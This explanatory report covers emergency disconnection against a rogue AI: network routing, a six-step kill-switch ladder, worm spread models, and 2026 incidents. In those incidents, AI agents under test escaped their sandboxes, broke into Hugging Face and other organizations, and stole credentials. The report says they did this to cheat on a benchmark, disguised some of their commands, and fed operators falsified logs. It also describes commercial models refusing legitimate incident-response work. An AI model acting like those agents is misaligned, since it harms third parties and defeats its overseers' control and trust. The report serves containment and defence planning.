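# Emergency disconnection against a rogue AI: network shutdowns, internet partition and kill switches

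## What could be cut off, and who controls it

Emergency disconnection means deliberately cutting off something an AI system needs to run or to act on the outside world, once the people responsible for the system can no longer control it. The thing cut off may be a set of accounts, a network connection, a data center or the data center's electricity. Disconnection has become a practical question as AI agents have spread. These are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or logging in to a service. A rogue AI campaign is an intrusion by such agents that spreads across machines or accounts outside their operator's control. It is one form of loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

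People often call the remedy a "kill switch", a term for any prepared way to stop a system or network on command. The switch can act on the model, the facility, the network, the power supply or the chip. Where it acts matters because a command that stops a model at its developer does not stop a copy on someone else's server.

Nobody has shut down a national network or a fleet of data centers to stop an AI system, so most of the evidence on whether it would work is indirect. It comes from computer worms, smaller incidents with AI agents, internet shutdowns that governments ordered for other reasons, outages, and engineering and legal analysis.

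### One packet, from a rented server to a victim abroad

Suppose an AI agent runs on a rented server in northern Virginia and attacks a hospital in Germany. The server is in a data center, a building that supplies many computers with power, cooling and network links. Several parties could stop the agent there. The firm renting the server can switch it off, the cloud company can suspend the firm's account, and the building's owner can cut the power or network cables. In a colocation data center, the owner provides only space and utilities, and tenants bring their own machines.

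To reach the hospital, the agent needs a numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns names such as example.org into these addresses, and the root servers are at the top of it. IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, lists 13 named authorities in *Root Name Servers*, with operators including the company Verisign, the University of Maryland and NASA. Twelve organizations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States, according to RAND's paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Shutting down the root servers would not necessarily stop the agent, because servers all over the internet keep copies of earlier answers, and an agent that already has the hospital's numerical address doesn't need the directory.

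The agent's message leaves the server as packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address, and routers pass them along. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), which sets out the routing standard, assumes that a router forwards a packet by its destination address alone. Routing can therefore make a destination unreachable, but it cannot separate the agent's packets from other traffic to the hospital. An operator who wants to sort traffic by sender or content also needs filters.

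The first network on the way belongs to the cloud company. It is an autonomous system, meaning a network or group of networks under one routing policy. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review by the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counts about 77,900 autonomous systems in the routing table as of January 2026. Some 11,400 of them carry traffic for other networks, and the remaining 66,500 are at the edge. Vermeer gives a total of about 200,000, but APNIC counts only those visible from its measuring point. Autonomous systems vary enormously in size. Amazon's main network announced almost 155 million addresses at the end of 2025, about 5 percent of all addresses announced in IPv4, the older of the two address formats in use. A provider that blocked that whole range to stop one rented server would cut off a great many uninvolved customers.

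Autonomous systems exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbors the blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbors compare each announced route with those they have from other networks, keep the best one and pass it on. To take a block out of service, a network sends a route withdrawal. It can also replace the route with another, or close its connection to the neighbor, which removes every route the two had exchanged.

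Withdrawing a route does not necessarily make its addresses unreachable. According to APNIC, a router that receives a withdrawal first searches the routes its other neighbors have announced. If one leads to the same addresses, the router switches to it and announces the new path. It passes the withdrawal on only when it has no alternative. Cutting one path therefore tends to move traffic to another, and a block of addresses disappears only after the last path has gone. Even then, an overloaded router may drop the update and keep advertising a "ghost" route to a destination that is no longer reachable.

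If every network withdrew its routes to the agent's server, packets could still leave the server for the hospital, because routers forward them using the hospital's address. The replies would not come back, and most intrusions depend on replies. A provider can get a similar effect on a smaller scale by null routing, which means its own network discards traffic to an address even while the route stays announced.

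The packet may go from the cloud company to a transit provider, which carries other networks' traffic, or to an internet exchange point, where many networks connect to pass traffic directly to each other. Vermeer cites an Internet Society count of more than 1,500 active exchange points. A few, including those in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London, São Paulo and Ashburn, Virginia, carry an outsized share of international traffic. But the packet may bypass the exchange points entirely, because large content companies link their networks over private lines, and some have invested in their own undersea cables.

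Submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents, and companies had more than 600 in service or planned in early 2025. Data sent from another continent to a hospital in Germany, for example, would probably cross one of these cables and then pass through the hospital's internet provider. The hospital's staff can disconnect the hospital from the internet without asking anyone, but this protects only the hospital.

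### A ladder of six steps

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper from October 2026, arranges these possible interventions in a ladder of six responses. For each, it identifies who would act and the likely reason for failure. In the table, a deployer is a company that puts a model to use, often one that another firm developed. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity.

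| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and credential revocation | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer does not control |
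| 4. Facility shutdown | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, exchange points, colocation operators | Many private parties must act, any missed path is a problem, and legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

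There are already some signs of trouble with the lowest-level controls. Colgan and colleagues point to indications that agents under test may be able to get around monitoring, and to agents that acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. Operators cannot revoke a credential unless they know it exists.

Model shutdown is closest to what the phrase "AI kill switch" usually suggests. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW described it as a company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes, with no physical switch involved. Very capable systems run across multiple computers, and according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) there is "no single plug to pull". OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.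 The company now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but such a shutdown would reach only the computers and accounts it has some control over. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stray copy could run in more places than could have produced it, and those places are smaller and harder to see.

At the higher steps, the main difficulty is getting consent. A cloud company that disconnects its own customer (step 2) controls the equipment involved. A transit provider that disconnects the same customer under a legal order (step 5) controls only one of several paths, so someone has to find the owners of the others and compel them to disconnect the customer too. Cutting grid power requires fewer parties, but it is the least precise and most expensive response, and on-site generators or batteries can defeat it.

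Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The agent may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause any of these by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so the white paper treats simultaneous failure as something an adversarial system would try to bring about. This argument concerns what such a system could do and isn't based on any recorded case. The ladder also covers only American authority and leaves out international coordination, which limits its use once copies have crossed a border.

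### Where the system runs, and who will cooperate

The easiest case is a system on known hardware run by a cooperative operator. The operator can revoke credentials, stop the model, disconnect the servers or close the facility, so the first four steps are all available and the last two should be unnecessary. But the operator may not notice in time or know every machine and account involved. Preparation helps. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, suggests that organizations let their security tools carry out some containment automatically. It also suggests authorizing internet and cloud providers in advance to act on an organization's behalf in certain incidents, such as large floods of hostile traffic.

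In the main scenario described by Colgan and colleagues, the hardware is known but its operator cannot or will not act. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and feeds the firm falsified logs so that the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

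In this scenario, detection comes late, revocation is incomplete and the developer has nothing to switch off. That leaves shutting down the facility, compelling disconnection or cutting grid power. The "operator" is two companies, the firm that runs the agent and the owner of the building, and the owner may be willing to pull the cables once somebody with authority explains why. If no private firm acts voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route, with grid power as a weak fallback. They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency.

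If copies have spread over many machines in many countries, shutting down the original model leaves them running. Facility shutdowns and power cuts work one site at a time, and only after someone has located the site. Detection and credential revocation still help, but thousands of organizations would have to carry them out in their own networks. Network measures become more attractive because they do not require anyone to find every copy. These measures include filters, internet shutdowns (deliberate disruptions of access for a region or country) and partitions, which split the internet into parts that cannot exchange traffic. They might slow further spread or keep the copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers the most extreme version, a global shutdown, and doubts that the United States could impose it alone or make it complete.

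An emergency can move between these categories, and a problem that starts on one server could become international within days. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, but they note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can copy itself to new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down at the original site is unlikely to work.

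### Stopping the spread and removing the copies

Security teams distinguish containment from eradication. In the NIST guidance, Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication comes afterwards, and may mean deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses that let the intruder in. Eradication requires a list of every affected machine and service. Estimating how far an incident has spread is often among the hardest parts of a response, they write, and a superficial estimate can let the incident continue indefinitely on unmonitored machines.

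Almost every measure on the ladder from step 2 upwards contains a rogue AI without removing it. A disconnected server can keep running its copy of the agent, which can still damage whatever the server controls. A server without power still has the copy on its disk, and the agent could run again once someone restores the power. For the same reason, Vermeer concludes that a shutdown of global routing would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI, and adds that people would then have to organize the eradication without the internet. Recovery from serious incidents often takes weeks or months even with working networks.

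Containment can still be worthwhile because it gives responders time, and for a cooperative operator with one data center it may be most of what is needed. However, a longer cleanup means either a longer disconnection or a greater risk that the campaign resumes after reconnection.

### Speed, completeness and cost

Any proposed disconnection has to pass three tests, and the first is speed. Decision latency is the time from the first detectable sign of an attack to an order that takes effect. It includes noticing, investigating, agreeing and finding the right person to call. Some delays are deliberate. Defenders occasionally let an intruder continue in a monitored environment to gather evidence, which Nelson and colleagues warn can be dangerous. The tolerable delay depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of compromised machines takes to double while spread is unchecked.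 With a hypothetical doubling time of six hours, a one-day delay leaves sixteen times as many machines to clean.

Completeness is the share of paths, accounts or copies that a measure reaches. How complete a measure must be depends on its aim. Cutting nine-tenths of the connections between two countries might usefully slow a campaign if its agents need to move large files, which can include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It might do little against agents that exchange short instructions over the remaining links.

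Another test is how much else stops working. Vermeer's list of functions that depend on the internet includes industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military. Suspending an account cuts off one customer, while a national shutdown cuts the connections that hospitals use to order supplies and defenders use to distribute repairs. The three tests also conflict. Waiting for better information makes it possible to cut less but delays the response, and closing the last paths usually means disconnecting many people who have nothing to do with the attack.

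## Models and records of worms: how fast people would have to decide

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Worms give the best measurements of how quickly something can spread across the internet before anyone organizes a response. Researchers tracked Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 closely enough to estimate their doubling times, and simulated how soon a quarantine would have had to begin to contain a worm.

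### The logistic model

To describe Code Red, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used the logistic equation, which epidemiologists apply to infections in a limited population:

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm, and di/dt is the rate at which that share grows. K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean. The growth rate would be K i if every hit on a vulnerable machine landed on a clean one. The factor (1 − i) removes the hits on machines that already have the worm. This correction hardly matters at 1 percent infection, halves the growth rate at 50 percent, and stops growth at 100 percent.

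Early in an outbreak, (1 − i) is close to 1, so the equation reduces to di/dt = K i. Its solution is i(t) = i₀e^(Kt), where i₀ is the share infected at the start. The doubling time T satisfies e^(KT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. Substituting T for K gives i(t) = i₀2^(t/T). If defenders act at time t + d instead of t, the infected share is i₀2^((t+d)/T), which is 2^(d/T) times as large. A given delay therefore multiplies the number of machines to clean up by the same factor whether the worm has reached ten machines or ten thousand.

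The model assumes that infected machines all attack at the same rate, choose targets at random and stay infected, and that nobody repairs anything. Repairs and firewalls slow a real worm, but other departures from the model can speed it up. For example, Code Red II, an unrelated worm released two weeks after the Code Red outbreak, favored addresses close to that of the machine it was on and spread rapidly once inside an organization's network.

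### Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry

Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three weeks before the main outbreak. An early version hardly spread. A programming error made every copy try the same addresses in the same order, so infections grew only linearly. A corrected version appeared on July 19, 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, measured its spread by counting the machines that sent probes to addresses where no computer existed. They found that it infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute.

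Their data fit a growth rate, K, of 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 per hour from a different site's records, which gives 23 minutes.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its code contained a cutoff date. It survived on machines with wrong clocks and began spreading again on August 1. This time K was about 0.7, for a doubling time of one hour. A working repair had been available during the eleven-day pause, and Staniford and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. The *Code-Red* study still counted roughly 275,000 infected addresses by the end of August 1.

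Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, by exploiting Microsoft database software. The worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and an infected machine could send that packet to thousands of addresses a second without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's traffic had clogged many networks.

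The doubling time of 8.5 seconds may be too long. The same report estimates that each infected machine found seven victims a minute, which by the formula above gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The published figure matches 1/K, the time in which one machine finds one victim and the population grows by a factor of 2.7. The report's doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes, also matches 1/K, for a K of 1.6 per hour. At either speed, Slammer had reached almost every machine it could infect long before the first filters were in place. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response, but this relieved their networks without limiting the spread.

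WannaCry, a worm that encrypted its victims' files in 2017, was slower. It hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). That total is too rough to calculate a doubling time from. A researcher cut the outbreak short by registering a web domain that the worm checked. As with Code Red and Slammer, a patch for the flaw had been available beforehand, in this case for months.

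### What a delay costs

The table applies 2^(d/T) to three delays (d) and three doubling times (T). The shortest doubling time is close to Slammer's, and the one-hour doubling time is Code Red's during its second outbreak.

| Doubling time | 10-minute delay | 2-hour delay | 3-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | No clean machines left | No clean machines left | No clean machines left |
| 1 hour | 1.12 times as many | 4 times as many | No clean machines left |
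| 1 day | 1.005 times as many | 1.06 times as many | 8 times as many |

A worm that doubles every ten seconds would double 60 times in ten minutes, growing by a factor of about a billion billion. No network has that many machines, so the worm would run out of machines to infect before then, and the formula for early growth would no longer apply. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, roughly Code Red's total, an outbreak that begins on one machine reaches half of them after about 18.5 doublings. That takes about three minutes if the worm doubles every ten seconds, 18.5 hours if it doubles every hour, and 18.5 days if it doubles every day.

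In the first case, people cannot decide in time, because three minutes is too short to recognize the attack, call the right people and agree on an order. If infections double every hour, people can spend two hours discussing it if they start early, since 50 infected machines become 200, but they cannot wait until the next morning. Daily doubling leaves time to investigate properly, although infections still grow eightfold over a long weekend and about a thousandfold if the campaign goes unseen for ten days.

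### Simulating a quarantine of the whole internet

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how fast and how complete an internet-wide quarantine would have to be. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. Each infected machine probed ten random addresses a second, and any probe that reached a vulnerable machine infected it at once. At these settings, each infected machine initially infects about three others per hour (K ≈ 3), somewhat faster than the real worm.

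Chance matters a great deal in the first minutes of an outbreak. After four hours the worm had reached 55 percent of its targets on average, but the level that 95 percent of runs stayed under was 80 percent. The researchers therefore judged each quarantine by this 95 percent level, measured after 24 hours, and called it completely effective if the level was no higher than 1 percent.

"Internet Quarantine" compared two methods of containing a worm. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from known infected machines, so every new infection must be added to the list. Content filtering drops any packet that contains a recognizable piece of the worm, so the first infection provides enough information to block all later ones. In the ideal case, where every machine took part, blacklisting worked if each infected machine was listed within 20 minutes, and content filtering worked if it began within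 two hours.

The 20 minutes follows from the model because, with K at 3 per hour, an infected machine needs about that long to find its next victim. If defenders block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, the worm keeps spreading and eventually reaches everything.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes to keep infection to 10 percent, and filtering had to react within 18 minutes, though another passage in the paper gives 18 minutes for a 1 percent limit. At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. Slammer averaged around 4,000 probes a second in its early phase.

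The researchers then dropped the assumption that every network filters traffic. They rebuilt the internet's routes from a routing table of July 19, 2001, which listed 11,582 autonomous systems, and allowed two hours to start filtering. When three-quarters of the systems filtered traffic at the edge of their customers' networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 20 best-connected providers limited it to a minority of those machines, and filtering by the top 40 kept it below 5 percent. Filtering by large providers worked much better because other networks' traffic passes through them.

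Under 1 percent of the internet's networks could therefore have contained Code Red, if all of them had agreed and acted within two hours. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even the top 100 providers could not hold infection below 18 percent, however fast they reacted. They covered 99.7 percent of the routes between networks, and the worm got through on the rest. The routing table now holds almost seven times as many networks, so a list of 40 providers drawn up in 2001 is a poor guide to how many would be needed today. The finding that a fast enough worm can spread through a few open routes depends less on the date.

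### How far an AI agent resembles a worm

The obvious difference between these worms and a self-copying AI agent is size. Slammer was 404 bytes and Code Red about 4 kilobytes, while an AI agent that copies itself completely must carry a model's weights and find hardware that can run them. Guan and colleagues built a worm of this kind and released it in an isolated laboratory network of 33 virtual machines. It used an openly available language model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Only five of the machines counted as having a GPU, and copies on the others sent their queries to a model running elsewhere.

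In 15 runs of seven days, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network. It reached half the network in about five days. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and growth was linear at first. With linear growth, a delay adds far fewer infections than the table above suggests. At the average pace of the first five days, roughly three machines a day, a three-day delay would have added about ten infected machines.

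These figures could overstate or understate how fast a worm would spread outside the laboratory. Every machine in the laboratory had at least one planted weakness, all of them could reach each other, and none ran defensive software. All the runs also used a shared pool of GPUs, so a worm that had to set up its own computing might have been slower. In separate tests, Guan and colleagues found that the worm could set up a working model on a captured GPU in 69 percent of attempts. However, the model was small and failed in more than half of its attempts to take over a machine, so a more capable one might spread faster. The speed of calls to the model also limited the worm, so running the model ten times faster could in principle cut five days to twelve hours.

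A worm's rate of spread can change suddenly, so a doubling time measured one day may not hold the next. In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they had accidentally included a file of the network's administrator passwords in the worm. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand, but they missed one process and it started a second wave, so a cleanup that misses one copy may have to begin again.

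An attack can also spread among AI agents without moving any weights, if it travels in the messages they exchange and the targets already have their own models. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects this spread by assuming that every compromised agent contacts five others per cycle of interaction, and that people or software clean up 5 percent of infections per cycle. With the most compliant model, on which 84 percent of attempts succeeded, one compromised agent would produce 4.2 more in the first cycle, and nearly the whole population would be infected after seven or eight cycles. Nobody has observed such an outbreak, and eight cycles could take minutes or days, depending on how often the agents interact.

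Many AI-run intrusions may not spread like worms. An agent can stay on one server and break into other machines from there, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, where its Claude Code tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Because the compromised machines don't attack others, the campaign grows only as fast as its computing power allows, and disconnecting the server or suspending the account stops further attacks. If the few hundred intrusions over several weeks in Colgan and colleagues' scenario grew exponentially, they would double roughly every three or four days. People who noticed growth at that rate could decide in time to limit it.

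However, AI agents may be harder to filter than classic worms. Content filtering allowed two hours to react to Code Red because all copies of the worm looked alike. Moore and colleagues note that a worm whose content keeps changing might need a separate signature for every infected machine, which would make filtering no better than blacklisting. An agent that composes a new attack for each target is close to such a worm. The prototype by Guan and colleagues left consistent traces, but they had deliberately given it no means of hiding them.

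### Automatic quarantine and its false alarms

The researchers who measured the Slammer worm concluded that defenses against fast worms must work automatically. But an automatic system will sometimes cut off the wrong machines. If a detector watched a million computers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day, it would disconnect a thousand healthy machines daily, even when there was no worm. This problem is worse with blacklisting, which blocks everything a flagged machine sends, than with a well-chosen content filter, which blocks less.

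Even a correct alarm can lead to a harmful block. Slammer was an ideal case for filtering because it used a network port (a numbered channel for one kind of service) that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the port for DNS or web pages, blocking that port might have done more damage than the worm, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Code Red did use the web port, and some sites protected themselves by blocking all incoming web requests. On the afternoon of the outbreak, a filter on a campus router also cut off the packet data that the *Code-Red* researchers were recording, so they could not tell how long the worm had kept up its peak rate.

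How much to automate depends on the doubling time. If a campaign doubles every hour, it grows by 12 percent while a person spends ten minutes checking an alarm, and that delay is worth accepting to avoid mistakenly shutting down a hospital or a bank. If it doubles every ten seconds, the whole outbreak happens within those ten minutes. The case for acting without a human is therefore strong only against very fast spread, and it is stronger for isolating single machines than for cutting off whole networks, where one error affects far more people.

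A milder response does less harm if the alarm is false. Microsoft's Scott Charney proposed that internet providers quarantine infected computers, clean them up and let them rejoin. Schneier notes in *Internet Quarantines* that some private networks already moved suspect machines to an area with very limited access. Another option is to limit how quickly any machine can connect to machines it has not contacted before. *Internet Quarantine* cites work suggesting that this limit, if applied to every machine, could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten with little effect on normal use. At that maximum, a campaign that doubled every hour would instead double every ten hours, and it would grow by 15 percent instead of fourfold during a two-hour decision. The limit would probably do less against an AI agent that works on one target for hours, because such an agent seldom needs to contact many new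 machines at once.

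## The AI agent incidents of 2026: how long detection and containment took

The AI agent incidents of 2026 show how long people can take to notice an attack. In the best-documented cases, AI developers were testing how well their models could hack. They ran the tests in closed environments with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but the agents reached real systems outside. In the table, a dash marks a missing date. All times in this section are in UTC.

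| Incident | First unauthorized action | First detection | Source identified | First containment step | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal package store | June 26 | June 27, by OpenAI | June 27 | July 5 | August 5 |
| Hugging Face | July 9; production systems from July 11 | By July 13, by Hugging Face | July 20 | July 13 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research servers | July 9 | July 19, by OpenAI | July 19 | July 19 | August 5 |
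| Three organizations, in Anthropic's tests | April (earliest) | July 23, by Anthropic | July 24 | July 23 | July 30 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August, by OpenAI | — | — | September 10, to the government |
| Google test | May | — | — | — | September |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | — | — | — | By September 25 |

### Hugging Face: two days to cut access, nine to find the source

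From July 11 to 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

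The models ran at OpenAI. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents installed a control script that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face could therefore separate the agents from the machines they had taken over by cutting network access, without touching the models.

It did so on July 13, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's reconstruction. A production machine had first leaked internal data at 04:38 on July 11, so the agents were inside for about 58 hours. They went from running commands on one machine to administrator control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

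Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts' priority was too low and nobody connected them in time. Most of the intrusion also happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted analysis of the company's alerts with exposing the attack, and says that a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

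The attack was already shrinking before Hugging Face cut access, so the disconnection may have done less to stop it than the timeline suggests. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and recorded actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 the next day.

After cutting off the agents' access, Hugging Face still had to revoke the passwords and keys they had stolen. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of these secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the encoding. Using AI cut the analysis from days to hours, but commercial models blocked much of the work as if the investigators were attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's models. The team switched to an openly available Chinese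 model on its own servers.

Finding the source took much longer. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, while investigating a break-in on its own servers, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were the attacker, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, but the companies made the connection only when they compared findings.

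By then nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and seven since they lost access. Nobody outside OpenAI could have asked for a model shutdown during the attack, because nobody knew which developer to call. Hugging Face could still cut its own connections without knowing whose model was attacking. A wrong guess about the source could also have consequences far beyond the two companies. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, observes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis.

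### OpenAI: early alerts and a ten-day shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the store, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

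The agents kept working for another week, until their activity crashed the store late on July 4. Responders then discovered the break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials on July 5. They brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. By 00:06 on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In June, detection took about a day and the decision to act took eight more, so faster detection alone would not have helped much.

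The response on July 19 was faster. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37. Five and a half hours is quick for a human investigation on a Sunday, but a campaign that doubled every hour would grow about 47-fold in that time. Between the alert and 17:37, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying server. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

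Cleanup took longer than the initial stop. In the early hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outgoing network access for its research workloads. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models most involved. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down another saved version of a model from the same family, which was receiving little traffic.

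A company that owned the models and the software managing them therefore needed ten days to find and stop the last known version. This is probably the most useful measurement from the 2026 incidents of how long full containment takes, although the work was less urgent by then because the attack on Hugging Face was over. Removing what the models had left behind was also difficult. On July 19, agents using a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator rights.

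METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so these times rest on the company's own account. The two organizations also describe the reliability of the agents' records differently. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Even if OpenAI is right, the agents were looking for ways to falsify records that investigators would need.

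### Anthropic: a search that began after someone else's disclosure

Anthropic started looking for similar cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 past test runs and stopped all its hacking tests on July 23. By July 24 it had identified six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27.

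The earliest incident happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either. Once somebody looked, they found the runs within two days. Stopping the tests prevented repeats but came too late to interrupt these attacks.

In one case, a third party acted much sooner. Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it about an hour later. The removal did not depend on identifying an AI agent as the source. Removing the package this quickly limited the number of victims, but 15 systems had already run it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

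Another run ended because the model, an internal research version, concluded that its target was real and stopped. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, concluded the same in all four of its runs but continued the attack. Developers therefore cannot rely on a model to stop itself. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

### The Medicare portal and Google's test

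Disclosure could take months even when the affected party was a government. The access to the Australian Medicare portal took place on June 18, and OpenAI became aware of it in August. The Australian government heard about it on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. From August until September 10, only OpenAI could act, and the portal's operators had no particular reason to revoke credentials or close connections.

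In September, Google confirmed an incident that dated from a test in May. The four-month gap is how long the incident took to become public. Without dates for detection or containment, it is unclear whether Google stopped the test immediately or much later.

### Pausing training and tool use

OpenAI and Anthropic both later paused work that had no direct part in the attacks. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported August 18). Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed Anthropic's own three incidents and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

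These pauses were partial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. By August 31, the tests and most of this training had resumed. Some work on OpenAI's next model, Astra, met the new security requirements, but many other workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to better-protected systems.

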